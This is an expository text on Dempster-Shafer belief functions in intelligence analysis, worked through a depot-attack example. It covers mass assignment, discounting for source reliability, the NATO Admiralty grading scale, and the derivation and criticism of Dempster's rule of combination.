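In Shafer's example, the probability of each code represents how often similar past evidence should have been read that way. An analyst can estimate these probabilities by reviewing a source's old reports. Suppose an informant has named a single group 20 times. In 12 cases he had good grounds for the name, in five he had only seen a truck that A and B both use, and in three he was repeating gossip. If he now names B, the masses are 12/20 = 0.6 on {B}, 5/20 = 0.25 on {A, B} and 3/20 = 0.15 on Θ. With so few cases, the 0.6 could easily be off by 0.1.

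The fraction of the time a source has been right is too high to use as the mass, because people who don't know the answer sometimes guess it. If a source knows the answer with probability p and otherwise picks one of three groups at random, he will be right with probability p + (1 − p)/3. A source who is right 80% of the time therefore has p = 0.7, so his report gets a mass of 0.7.

Often nobody finds out which reports were right. *Characterization of experts in crowdsourcing platforms* (2016) estimates how exact and how precise each online volunteer is from all the volunteers' answers to the same questions, without a list of correct answers. Methods of this kind cannot reliably detect a mistake that most of the volunteers share.

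### How analysts have supplied the numbers

In Cleckner's thesis, an analyst is trying to work out which of three sectors the enemy will attack. A report indicates a strong possibility of an attack in sector 1 or 2 and a slight possibility of one in sector 3. The analyst assigns a mass of 0.6 to {1, 2}, 0.2 to {3} and 0.2 to the whole frame, {1, 2, 3}. Cleckner does not divide the 0.6 between sectors 1 and 2 because a sensor that detects troops on a road between two sectors cannot show which one they are heading for.

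The 0.2 on sector 3 is more doubtful. It is right if some of the evidence points to sector 3, but if "slight possibility" only means that nobody can rule sector 3 out, the 0.2 belongs on the whole frame. Moving it there leaves the plausibility of sector 3 at 0.4 but lowers the belief in it from 0.2 to zero.

Cleckner wrote a program that prompts the user for a set of answers and its mass. It checks that each mass is between 0 and 1 and that the total does not exceed 1, and it lets the user correct a set entered twice. The analyst must choose the numbers, a task Cleckner calls "formidable". He knew of no database from which to extract the probabilities of enemy intentions. Even the standard signs of an attack were vague. Before using "extensive artillery preparation" as evidence, someone would have to define "extensive", perhaps as a number of rounds per hour.

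The Structured Evidential Argumentation System (SEAS) is the graded-scale system that Lowrance developed at the research institute SRI International. *Designing a System for Structured Assessment of Compliance Risk*, by Lowrance and Ragoobeer, describes a version for the US Internal Revenue Service, which used it to examine a tax shelter. A template breaks the problem into multiple-choice questions, typically with five answers in words, each coloured on a scale from green to red. The answers should be as concrete as possible, so that users can recognise the one that fits. If the evidence does not narrow the choice to one, the analyst can select several, much as mass can go on a subset.

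Analysts can combine the answers to several questions with Dempster's rule or use a simpler option that Lowrance and Ragoobeer describe, which is to take the highest answer. The colours spare analysts from choosing between 0.6 and 0.65, but Dempster's rule requires numbers, so someone still has to decide how much mass to assign to an orange light.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built a tool for comparing competing scenarios using indicators arranged in layers. *A Layered Dempster-Shafer Approach to Scenario Construction and Analysis* argues that this approach puts less load on the analyst than a Bayesian network, because the analyst doesn't have to specify a complete joint probability distribution. For ten yes-or-no indicators, that distribution has 1,023 independent numbers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bayesian networks, which need far fewer numbers when each indicator depends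 directly on only a few others.

For a yes-or-no question, the analyst can also mark a point in a triangle whose corners stand for "yes", "no" and "don't know". The point's position gives the three masses. *Support for argument structures review and assessment* links verbal scales to such a triangle and converts the answers to belief functions.

There is little evidence on whether people can supply masses consistently. Curley and Golden (1994), in *Using belief functions to represent degrees of belief*, noted a lack of empirical tests. Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, had people use belief functions to express how strongly one to three pieces of evidence supported the possible conclusions in invented legal cases, but still described most earlier work on the theory as theoretical. The tax authority's trial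 of SEAS assessed whether the system was likely to be useful. Of the panel's ratings, 30 were the highest of five and ten the second highest, but they don't show whether two analysts would pick the same colour for the same evidence. A team can check this by having two people enter the same reports separately.

### Halves and zeros

Denœux warns his students against splitting the mass on "A or B" equally between A and B. In Cleckner's example, a report supports "X or Y or Z" with mass 0.6. Dividing this into three masses of 0.2 gives "X or Y" twice as much support as Z, though the report did not distinguish between X, Y and Z.

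In the depot case, splitting the guard's 0.7 equally between {A} and {B} also creates a conflict with report 2, which puts 0.6 on {B}. Combining the reports then assigns 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 to "A and B at once", which is impossible on this frame. If the 0.7 stays on {A, B}, the two reports do not conflict.

Another common mistake is to rule out an answer because the source did not mention it. Assigning zero mass to {C} does no harm, but if C's plausibility is zero, it stays zero under Dempster's rule, as it did for the irises.

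This can easily happen with report 2. Its source said only "B", and an analyst who has just read the guard's report might put the remaining 0.4 on {A, B}. That counts the guard's evidence twice and rules out C. The 0.4 should go on Θ unless the source would have noticed C's involvement. An informant who knows nobody in C provides no evidence against C by not mentioning it. But if a working camera covered the only road from C's base and recorded no traffic that night, the analyst has a "not C" report and should enter it separately, with its own mass.

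## Allowing for the reliability of the source

An informant can sound certain and still be wrong, so the analyst has to judge the source as well as the statement. **Discounting**, which Shafer included in his 1976 book, separates these two judgements. The analyst first assigns mass to the report's claim as if the source were reliable, then moves part of that mass to the whole frame.

### The discounting formula

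Let α be the probability that the source is unreliable. The new masses are

m′(X) = (1 − α) m(X) for every subset X except Θ, and

m′(Θ) = (1 − α) m(Θ) + α.

In the depot case, the guard says "A or B" and expresses no doubt, so the analyst starts with m({A, B}) = 1. If there is a 0.3 chance that the guard is unreliable, m′({A, B}) = 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and m′(Θ) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. These are the masses of report 1.

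As in Shafer's example of the witness Betty, "unreliable" means that the source's statement has no bearing on the answer. *Information correction and fusion using belief functions* (Pichon, 2019) gives the example of a broken watch. It may happen to show the right time, but nobody can tell whether it does by looking at it.

The formula also works when the source is unsure. In another of Pichon's examples, a sensor assigns a mass of 0.8 to "airplane or glider" and 0.2 to "helicopter", and there is a 0.3 chance that the sensor is unreliable. Discounting reduces these masses to 0.56 and 0.14 and assigns the remaining 0.30 to the whole frame. The first mass is still four times the second. The plausibility of "helicopter" rises from 0.2 to 0.44, because a sensor that may be unreliable provides weaker evidence against it.

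*Proposition of a semi-automatic possibilistic information scoring process*, by Lesot, Delavallade and colleagues, applies the same arithmetic to the question of whether an organisation called the Caucasus Emirate was responsible for the Moscow metro bombing of March 2010. For each statement, it multiplies the certainty the speaker expressed by the speaker's reliability.

| Speaker | Statement | Certainty | Reliability | Support |
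| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head of the Russian security agency | it could be involved | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 for |
| Leader of the Caucasus Emirate | it is not involved | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 against |
| Russian Home Secretary | it is involved | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 for |

Lesot and colleagues work in possibility theory, a related framework, but when there are only two possible answers, each row amounts to a simple support assignment. They let reliability depend on the topic, because someone may be competent on one subject but not another. The security chief, for example, was well placed to know about the attack but may not have been objective.

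An analyst can easily discount a report twice by accident. The guard's 0.7 already allows for his unreliability, so a colleague who finds it in the file and applies α = 0.3 again will get 0.49. An analyst who decides that an earlier discount was unjustified can reverse it by dividing the masses on the subsets smaller than Θ by 1 − α and giving the remainder to Θ. Pichon, Mercier and colleagues (2015), in *Proposition and learning of some belief function contextual correction mechanisms*, mention a mail-sorting system that uses both discounting and its reversal to correct the output of address readers. Differences in notation can also cause mistakes. In *Threat assessment of a possible Vehicle-Born Improvised Explosive Device using DSmT* (2010), a worked example about a suspected car bomb, α stands for the reliability of a source instead of the doubt about it.

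### Hearsay

Suppose the guard told a patrol commander what he saw, and the commander told the analyst. The analyst trusts the guard to degree 0.7 and trusts the commander to pass on messages correctly to degree 0.9. By the rule that Hooper used in 1699 for successive testimony, the report deserves the product of the two:

p₁ × p₂ = 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

Discounting twice gives the same result, with 0.63 on {A, B} and 0.37 on Θ. *From Unreliable Sources*, a Bayesian critique of how intelligence services assess human sources, uses the same rule. Trust falls quickly along a chain, to 0.53 after six people with a reliability of 0.9 each.

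The rule assumes that the guard's reliability and the commander's are independent. If the commander only passes on stories he has checked, the ones that reach the analyst are more reliable than the guard's average, and 0.63 is too low. The rule also assumes that a failure leaves no information. A commander who tends to shorten "A or B" to "B" leaves part of the message intact, so when he says "B", some of the mass should go on {A, B}, as it did for the intercepted call about "the cousins". In either case, the commander's account is not a second report alongside the guard's.

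### The Admiralty scale

Many intelligence reports arrive with a grade for the source. The usual system is the Admiralty Code, or NATO system, which defence and security organisations have used since the 1940s. It has a letter for the source and a number for the information, so a report marked B2 comes from a "usually reliable" source and is rated "probably true".

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
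| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | completely reliable | 1 | confirmed by other sources |
| B | usually reliable | 2 | probably true |
| C | fairly reliable | 3 | possibly true |
| D | not usually reliable | 4 | doubtful |
| E | unreliable | 5 | improbable |
| F | reliability cannot be judged | 6 | truth cannot be judged |

The scale has no official probabilities, so the analyst must choose an α for each letter. *A Semantic-Based Model to Assess Information for Intelligence* (Besombes, Cholvy and Dragos, 2012) reproduces the NATO definitions, which narrow the choice for two grades. A source with grade D has proved unreliable "more often than not", which suggests an α above 0.5. A source with grade E is "unworthy of any confidence", which suggests an α of 1. The two mappings below respect both definitions but are otherwise arbitrary.

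| Letter | α, lenient mapping | α, strict mapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| E | 1 | 1 |
| F | none | none |

How much the choice matters depends on what the analyst does with the report. The next table gives the belief in "A or B" when every source is graded B and reports "A or B".

| Sources | Lenient | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
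| One source | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| One source, through a second | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Two independent sources | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The two mappings differ most for hearsay. Even when two independent sources agree and the results look close, the plausibility of C is three times as high under one mapping (0.12) as under the other (0.04). If the judgement depends on the mapping, the analyst should say so when reporting it.

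Officers disagree about what such words mean. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) describes a study in which officers' probabilities for "probable" ranged from 0.10 to 0.99, and those for "improbable" from 0 to 0.70. Both words come from the number half of the scale, but "usually reliable", from the letter half, is hardly more exact.

A source's track record would be a better basis for α, and NATO's definitions refer to past use. *From Unreliable Sources* objects that most human sources have made too few reports to give a meaningful frequency of correct ones. An enemy can also build a good record by supplying many true but trivial reports before a single harmful lie. A source with grade B for reports on troop canteens may therefore deserve a much higher α when he names the group behind a major attack.

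### Why F is not E

Grade E means the source has a bad record, and grade F means the source has no record. An analyst who gives an E believes that the source is unreliable, while an analyst who gives an F has belief 0 that the source is reliable and belief 0 that the source is unreliable.

The discounting formula doesn't capture this difference. As Pichon and colleagues point out, its result depends only on the degree of belief that the source is reliable. That degree is zero for both letters, so all the mass goes to Θ in both cases. But the analyst may later learn more about an F source, so she should keep his original statement on file to discount it again with a better α.

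She may also know something about similar sources. If 40% of first-time informants in that region have proved reliable, an α of 0.6 is reasonable for a new one. Even without such figures, officers seem to treat F as a middling grade. Icard reports experiments by Mandel and colleagues in which the average probability that people attached to F fell between those for C and D. An α of about 0.5 would match that habit, but half the mass would then rest on no evidence about the source.

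### When confirmation counts twice

The numbers from 1 to 6 cause a different problem, because an officer gives a report a 1 if other, independent sources confirm it. Suppose two guards at different gates both say "A or B", and each has an α of 0.3. The probability that both are unreliable is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the belief in "A or B" should be 0.91.

Suppose that an officer gives both reports a grade of 1 because each confirms the other, and the analyst therefore lowers both values of α to 0.1. Combining the reports then gives a belief of 0.99. The remaining doubt has fallen from 9% to 1% without any new information, because the agreement between the guards has been counted twice, once in the grades and again in the combination.

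The analyst can avoid this by taking α from the letter alone and entering each confirming report separately. The number is useful if the confirming reports are missing from the file. The grades from 3 to 5 need similar care, because they depend on how well a report fits the known behaviour of the target. *From Unreliable Sources* equates this fit with a Bayesian prior probability. If the analyst has already entered her general knowledge of the three groups as a separate assignment, she uses that knowledge twice when she lowers the mass of a report because the behaviour it describes is out of character.

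Laurence Cholvy, Vincent Nimier and various colleagues have criticised the standard on related grounds. Besombes, Cholvy and Dragos consider a report that several sources support but that contradicts information already on file. By the definitions, it should get both a 1 and a 5. They also note that 6 means "truth cannot be judged", which implies that the other five numbers are judgements of truth. A 1 would then mean that the report is true, yet several sources can agree and all be wrong. They object to basing the letters on a record of past use because this ignores the conditions in which the source is working now.

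Besombes, Nimier and Cholvy, in *Information evaluation in fusion using information correlation*, propose measuring how strongly one piece of information bears on another. In the 2012 version, an operator gives each pair a number from −1, if the first contradicts the second, to +1, if it confirms it. The order matters, because "it rained last night" implies that the road is wet, but a wet road does not prove that it rained. Each report's score starts as the reliability of its source, and the scores of related reports then raise or lower it. This removes the clash between 1 and 5 but also builds corroboration into the final score, so an analyst who plans to use Dempster's rule should take the starting score.

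*An Extension of STANAG2022 for Information Scoring* keeps the two parts of the NATO standard and adds two more, the proficiency of the source and the likelihood of the information. Proficiency is worth scoring separately because an honest guard may be bad at recognising trucks.

### How officers use the scale

NATO doctrine tells officers to judge the source and the information independently. Icard reviews several studies that suggest they don't. In 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace examined 695 pairs of grades from US Army field exercises. Of these, 608 (87%) were on the diagonal of the scale, where the letter and the number have the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on). The officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations.

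Some correlation is expected, because good sources tend to provide true information. The grade B2 also accounts for much of the result, since it made up 518 of the 695 pairs. Only 90 of the other 177, about half, were on the diagonal. Having so many sources with the same letter is a more serious problem for discounting. If three quarters of reports are graded B, the letter does little to separate good sources from bad ones, and the α chosen for B largely determines the results.

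*From Unreliable Sources* cites an explanation by Irwin and Mandel, who suggest that B2 is a safe grade for the officer because it makes the information look valuable without making the officer look overconfident or uncritical.

In 1975, Samet asked 37 intelligence officers how likely a report with a given reliability letter was to have each credibility number, and vice versa. The answers of 27 officers showed a strong dependence between the two, and the other ten treated them as independent. Samet also asked how likely reports with various combined grades were to be true. For 35 of the officers, the number accounted for 76.6% of the combined judgement and the letter for 23.4%. In a later study, 55 officers rated 40 messages, and credibility again had the most influence on perceived quality, at 57%.

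*The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people. Ratings of trustworthiness depended more on the letter than on the number. This doesn't necessarily contradict Samet, since trustworthiness describes a source more naturally than a fact. How likely participants said they were to use the information followed their ratings of its accuracy, not its trustworthiness. When they rated the same information again, they were less consistent if one grade was high and the other low, or if both were at the same extreme, than if the two roughly matched.

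Icard proposes a formal logic that follows the officers' habits. Each message starts with a degree of credibility from 1 to 6, which is then adjusted according to the source's reliability letter. When he reduces both scales to three levels, the resulting order agrees with an earlier ranking of messages by truth and honesty. That ranking places a false message from an honest source above a true message from a dishonest one, because the dishonest source means to deceive.

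This suits a service that wants one final grade for each message. It is a poor first step when combining reports with Dempster's rule, because the starting number already reflects what other sources have said. Officers do give the number the most weight, but this does not prove that they should.

### Ignorant sources and lying sources

Discounting treats an unreliable source as ignorant, but a lie from a source who knows the answer carries information. If a man knows who attacked the depot and falsely says "C", the attacker was A or B.

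In *Relevance and truthfulness in information correction and fusion*, Pichon, Dubois and Denœux extend discounting to cover both cases. A source is **relevant** if he has useful information about the question, and **truthful** if he passes on what he knows. Suppose a source says "C", and the analyst thinks the source is relevant with probability 0.8 and, independently, truthful with probability 0.75.

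| State of the source | Probability | Meaning of "C" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant and truthful | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | {C} |
| Relevant and lying | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | {A, B} |
| Not relevant | 0.2 | Θ |

The masses are therefore 0.6 on {C}, 0.2 on {A, B} and 0.2 on Θ. In general, the mass stays on the subset the source named if he is truthful, moves to the **complement** (all the answers he did not name) if he is lying, and moves to the whole frame if he is irrelevant.

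Ordinary discounting with α = 0.4 would also give C a belief of 0.6, but with a plausibility of 1. Here the plausibility is 0.8, because the possible lie is evidence against C. The effect is stronger if the same source says "A or B". The complement is then C alone, so the possible lie gives C a belief of 0.2 even though the source did not mention C.

An analyst should therefore have grounds for suspecting a lie before using this correction. A bad record is not enough, because someone who knows nothing and names one of three groups at random will be wrong two times out of three. Only a worse record than that points to lying. If the analyst cannot tell whether a relevant source is lying, the statement could mean {C} or {A, B}, which together make up the whole frame. Pichon, in *Equivalence of Correction and Fusion Schemes Under Meta-Independence of Sources*, shows that the mass goes to the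 whole frame whenever more than one state of the source remains possible. Suppose the analyst splits her belief about the source above into 0.6 for truthful, 0.1 for lying and 0.3 for "can't tell". The masses become 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 on {C}, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 on {A, B} and the remaining 0.44 on Θ.

"Lying" in this sense need not be deliberate. Pichon and colleagues imagine a murder with four suspects, two of whom, Eloy and Conrad, now have beards. A witness named Jane says that the murderer had a beard. She knows that it was Linus or Aeneas, who had beards when she last saw the suspects. Since then those two have shaved and Eloy and Conrad have grown beards, so her statement points to the wrong pair.

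If only Conrad and Linus have changed, Jane's statement means "Eloy or Linus". She is then misleading about two of the suspects and right about the other two. Pichon and colleagues consider this partial form more realistic in many cases, since it is a strong assumption that a source reverses the truth about every answer. The guard at the depot could make the same kind of mistake. If B has sold its trucks to C without his knowledge, his "A or B" should be read as "A or C".

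Pichon also proves that if the sources behave independently, correcting each report separately and then combining them gives the same result as considering all the sources' possible states together. Two informants who have agreed on a cover story are not independent, because if one is lying, so is the other.

### Doubt that depends on the answer

A source's reliability often depends on which answer is correct, and a single α cannot represent this. Pichon and colleagues give the example of a mercury thermometer, which works between −38 °C and 356 °C and is useless outside that range. Mercier and colleagues developed **contextual discounting**, which allows a different α for each answer or group of answers.

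Suppose an informant says with certainty that group B did it. He knows group A's members well but hardly knows group C's. The analyst judges that the chance α that he is unreliable is 0.1 if A did it and 0.4 if C did it. For each of these two groups, the analyst adds the group to the informant's answer with weight α and leaves it out with weight 1 − α.

| Groups added to "B" | Subset | Mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
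| None | {B} | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| A | {A, B} | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| C | {B, C} | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| A and C | Θ | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |

The plausibility of A is now 0.1 and that of C is 0.4, the same as the two values of α. The informant's statement is strong evidence against A, whose involvement he would probably have noticed, and weaker evidence against C. Any doubt about his reliability when B is guilty has no effect, because his answer already includes B.

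Ordinary discounting is the special case in which the whole frame forms one group with a single α. An α of 0.4 then leaves 0.6 on {B}. Giving A and C separate values of 0.4 would leave only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on {B}, because the method treats these as independent doubts.

The meaning of α depends on the discounting scheme. *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* (2013) proposes three other schemes, for a source that overstates its belief in certain answers. In one example, a sensor may be too confident about helicopters and rockets, with α = 0.4, and 40% of the mass on "rocket" moves to the whole frame. In Mercier's method, an α of 0.4 for helicopters and rockets would leave a report of "rocket" counting as strongly against "airplane" as before. To weaken the evidence against "airplane", the analyst has to attach the doubt to airplanes.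 Likewise, "He is unreliable about C" could mean that he accuses C too readily or that he fails to notice when C is guilty, and the two call for different corrections.

An analyst who has enough past cases with known answers can estimate the separate values of α. One method counts how often a source confuses each answer with each of the others. Pichon and colleagues object that this method ignores lucky guesses. Another method, which they extend, chooses the values that bring the corrected reports closest to the known answers. Both methods are better suited to a sensor with thousands of recorded readings than to an informant with 20 old reports.

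## Combining independent reports with Dempster's rule

Once each report has its masses, the analyst can work out what the reports imply together. **Dempster's rule** multiplies every mass in one assignment by every mass in the other and gives each product to the answers that the two subsets share. If they share none, the analyst discards the product and scales up the remaining masses until they again sum to 1. For any non-empty subset X,

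m₁₂(X) = Σ m₁(Y) m₂(Z) / (1 − κ), summing over all Y and Z with Y ∩ Z = X,

where

κ = Σ m₁(Y) m₂(Z), summing over all Y and Z with Y ∩ Z = ∅.

The discarded total κ is the **conflict** between the reports, and dividing by 1 − κ is called **normalisation**. The rule applies only to reports that are distinct, meaning that their uncertainties are independent. We assume for now that the three depot reports are distinct.

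### The depot reports, one at a time

Report 1 assigns a mass of 0.7 to {A, B}, and report 2 assigns 0.6 to {B}. Each cell below shows the product of its row and column masses and the subset that receives that product.

| | Report 2: {B}, 0.6 | Report 2: Θ, 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report 1: {A, B}, 0.7 | {B}, 0.42 | {A, B}, 0.28 |
| Report 1: Θ, 0.3 | {B}, 0.18 | Θ, 0.12 |

Two cells have the intersection {B}, so the combined masses are 0.6 on {B}, 0.28 on {A, B} and 0.12 on Θ. No intersection is empty, so κ = 0 and the masses need no rescaling.

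The belief in B is 0.6, the same as from report 2 alone, but the guard's report lowers the plausibility of C from 0.4 to 0.12.

Report 3 puts 0.5 on {C}. The analyst combines it with the result so far.

| | Report 3: {C}, 0.5 | Report 3: Θ, 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {B}, 0.60 | ∅, 0.30 | {B}, 0.30 |
| {A, B}, 0.28 | ∅, 0.14 | {A, B}, 0.14 |
| Θ, 0.12 | {C}, 0.06 | Θ, 0.06 |

Now κ = 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44. Dividing the other four products by 0.56 gives 0.536 on {B}, 0.25 on {A, B}, 0.107 on {C} and 0.107 on Θ. The next table shows how belief and plausibility change as the reports are combined.

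| Reports combined | A: Bel, Pl | B: Bel, Pl | C: Bel, Pl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0, 0.4 | 0.6, 1 | 0, 0.12 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0.357 | 0.536, 0.893 | 0.107, 0.214 |

B remains well ahead, partly because of the guard's report. Without it, reports 2 and 3 would give B a belief of 0.43 and C 0.29. An analyst who discarded the guard's report because it added nothing to the belief in B would have lost its evidence against C.

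### Order, agreement and certainty

The analyst can combine the reports in any order or grouping and get the same final masses, because the rule is commutative and associative. But if the reports contradict each other completely (κ = 1), no mass is left to rescale and the rule gives no answer.

The conflict at each step does depend on the order. If the analyst combines reports 2 and 3 first, κ is 0.30 at that step and 0.20 when report 1 is added. The surviving fractions still multiply to 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. A low κ at the latest step does not rule out conflict elsewhere in the file, so the analyst should keep a running product of the surviving fractions.

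Combining an assignment with a vacuous one leaves it unchanged, because each subset keeps all of its mass when intersected with Θ. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, call the vacuous assignment the "neutral element" of the rule. A completely discounted source therefore has no effect on the result and needs no special treatment. Entering the same report twice does change the result. Combining Report 2 with itself gives B a belief of 0.84, because the rule has no check for duplicates.

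When two sources support the same subset with masses p₁ and p₂, the only product that stays on Θ is the one in which both doubts meet. The combined belief is therefore

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which is Hooper's formula of 1699. If a new source named B with mass 0.5, reports 2 and 4 together would give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Weak reports can add up to a good deal. Ten of them with a mass of 0.2 each give 0.89, which is a reason to be strict about whether they really are ten reports.

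An established fact enters as an assignment with mass 1 on the subset F that the fact allows. Each existing mass moves to the part of its subset inside F, and any mass wholly outside F becomes conflict. In terms of plausibility,

Pl(X given F) = Pl(X ∩ F) / Pl(F).

If the analyst learns, after combining all three reports, that A's fighters were elsewhere, the 0.25 on {A, B} moves to {B}, whose belief rises to 0.786. If B's fighters were elsewhere instead, the 0.536 on {B} disappears and the 0.25 moves to {A}. Dividing the remaining masses by their total, 0.464, gives A a belief of 0.54 and C a belief of 0.23. A goes from zero belief to leading suspect because the guard's evidence had been assigned to {A, B} without being divided between them.

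If all the masses start on single answers, this operation is ordinary Bayesian conditioning. In *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) use this kind of connection to argue that Dempster's rule is inherently probabilistic and extends Bayes' rule.

If any one of the inputs is an ordinary probability distribution, the combined result is one too. In an example from the Defence Science and Technology Group, one sensor assigns 0.7 to "friendly, type 1", 0.2 to "hostile, type 2" and 0.1 to "neutral, type 1". Another sensor cannot tell friendly from neutral, and assigns 0.6 to "type 1, friendly or neutral" and 0.4 to "hostile, type 2". The conflict is again 0.44, and the combined masses are 0.75 for friendly, 0.14 for hostile and 0.11 for neutral, with no mass left on the pair "friendly or neutral". The split between friendly and neutral comes entirely from the first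 sensor, so if its 0.7 and 0.1 were guesses, a reader could mistake them for a finding.

### The argument for striking out contradictions

To show why the analyst may discard 0.44 of the mass, Shafer adds a second woman, Jane, to his story of coded messages. Like Betty, Jane makes a true statement, and Sally independently draws a code for it.

The receiver decodes the two messages with every possible pair of codes. Each pair's probability is the product of the two codes' probabilities. If a pair produces the statements "B" and "C", Sally cannot have used it, because both women told the truth. The receiver discards such pairs and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as one would after learning that some outcomes of a lottery had not occurred.

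The depot reports use a simpler code, in which each source is either reliable or uninformative. The three sources therefore have eight possible joint states. Their reliabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Reliable sources | Probability | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.21 | B |
| 2 only | 0.09 | B |
| 1 only | 0.14 | A or B |
| 3 only | 0.06 | C |
| none | 0.06 | A, B or C |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.21 | contradiction |
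| 1 and 3 | 0.14 | contradiction |
| 2 and 3 | 0.09 | contradiction |

The contradictory states add up to 0.44, and rescaling the other five gives the same masses as the multiplication table. This normalisation also revises the probability that each source is reliable. It falls from 0.7 to 0.625 for source 1 and from 0.6 to 0.54 for source 2. For source 3 it falls from 0.5 to 0.11, because in the surviving states source 3 can be reliable only if both of the others are unreliable.

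Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, ran this model as a simulation. One source supports a claim and has decisive evidence with probability 0.8. Another opposes the claim and has decisive evidence with probability 0.3. Decisive evidence is always right, so both sources cannot have it, and the program discards and redraws any round in which both do. Dempster's rule gives

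Bel = 0.8 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.737

and

Pl = 1 − (0.3 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.921.

In 73.59% of the retained rounds of the simulation, only the supporting source had decisive evidence. The opposing source lacked decisive evidence in 92.05% of the retained rounds.

The agreement confirms the arithmetic, but it isn't evidence that intelligence sources behave this way, because the programmers built the redraw into the model. Tammet and colleagues also consider two independent searches, one for passages that support a claim and one for passages that contradict it. Both searches can succeed because documents disagree. The chance of finding support and no contradiction is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, with no rescaling.

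Whether it is correct to strike out the contradictions therefore depends on what "reliable" means. If it means that the source is right, striking them out is correct, because two reliable sources cannot contradict each other. But two reliable sources can contradict each other if the word only means honest and competent. For example, an honest guard who knows his trucks would still be wrong if C had stolen one. An analyst who based the 0.7 on the guard's record of honesty therefore does not yet have a number to use in Dempster's rule.

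### Where the conditions fail

Shafer's derivation holds only if the codes are drawn independently and nobody has chosen the statements in a systematically misleading way. He illustrates the second condition with the three prisoners puzzle.

One of Art, Bob and Carl will be executed, and Art gives each a probability of one third. He persuades a jailer to name one of the other two who will go free, and the jailer names Carl. Conditioning on the fact that Carl will go free, by Bayes' rule or Dempster's, raises Art's probability of dying to one half. But it would have risen just as much if the jailer had named Bob, so Art could have reached one half without asking. The mistake is to ignore how the jailer chose whom to name, since he would never have named Art. If he picks at random between Bob and Carl when both are to go free, Art's probability stays at one third.

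Intelligence sources can have the same bias. Suppose an allied service knows who attacked the depot but, for political reasons, will never clear group A. When it truthfully reports "not C", the analyst should not treat the report as evidence against A.

*Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects the rule altogether, arguing that multiplying the masses treats the two assignments as if they described independent phenomena, when they are supposed to describe the same one. In its example, two sources agree about how biased a coin is, but the rule gives a larger bias than either source does. If both give heads 0.8 and tails 0.2, for instance, the rule gives heads 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94.

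That result is clearly wrong, but Shafer had already excluded such cases. The 0.8 is the chance that the coin will land heads, so it helps determine the answer itself, whereas Betty's 0.9 is only the chance that her message means what it appears to mean. A single coin toss is decided by chance only once, and Shafer warns against combining assignments if more than one of them describes chances of that kind. An analyst can enter B's share of past raids as one assignment beside the reports, but should not enter two colleagues' estimates of that share as two assignments. The objection is a good argument against using the rule to pool opinions about a frequency, but it does not apply to combining reports from two fallible witnesses.

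Frans Voorbraak's criticism also concerns the witnesses. *On the justification of Dempster's rule of combination* (1991) turned to the coded messages because the stated requirements for using the rule were not clear enough, and found that few real cases satisfy them. *Combining Unreliable Pieces of Evidence* (1995) went further and called the rule invalid, arguing that anyone who applies it makes unrealistic assumptions without noticing.

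Much of this seems right for human sources. An informant's reliability isn't set at random before he decides what to say. He may be careful when he accuses A and careless when he accuses C, or he may have heard that someone else accused B and want to protect B. Shafer's defence is that the coded message is a standard of comparison, which evidence only has to resemble closely enough. Dempster's rule doesn't specify how close is enough, so the analyst has to judge.

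Dempster's rule also presents a difficulty when sources agree. Suppose two sources, each with a reliability of 0.6, both name B. No state is contradictory, so the rule leaves both reliabilities at 0.6. A Bayesian would raise them, because two ignorant sources would not often pick the same name. If three groups were equally likely beforehand and an ignorant source picks among them at random, the agreement raises each reliability to 0.77.

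Shafer discusses a version of this problem using a model by Enrique Ruspini, which includes a probability for the event that the witnesses describe. He accepts that, within such a model, it would be hard to justify treating the witnesses as independent, since the truth influences what both of them say. He replies that there is usually no evidence for the extra probabilities, and that speculation about them can outweigh the evidence there is. This is reasonable if the analyst knows nothing about how ignorant sources behave. But if she knows that they tend to guess, or that they all repeat the same popular suspicion, she has evidence that Dempster's rule does not use.

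### Deriving the rule from axioms

Other defenders start from properties that any combination method should have and show that only Dempster's rule has them. In *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, Wilson (2013) proves that two fairly simple assumptions, one of which he expresses using Bayesian conditioning, are enough to determine the rule.

Pichon and Denœux review several earlier proofs, most of which require that the order of the reports not matter. Their own proof splits each assignment into elementary pieces of evidence, each bearing on a single subset. It requires that the pieces be combined subset by subset and that a vacuous report change nothing. Of the rules that meet both requirements, the one that multiplies the pieces commits the least belief. The proof covers only assignments that leave some mass on Θ, but the analyst can always ensure this by discounting a report very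 slightly.

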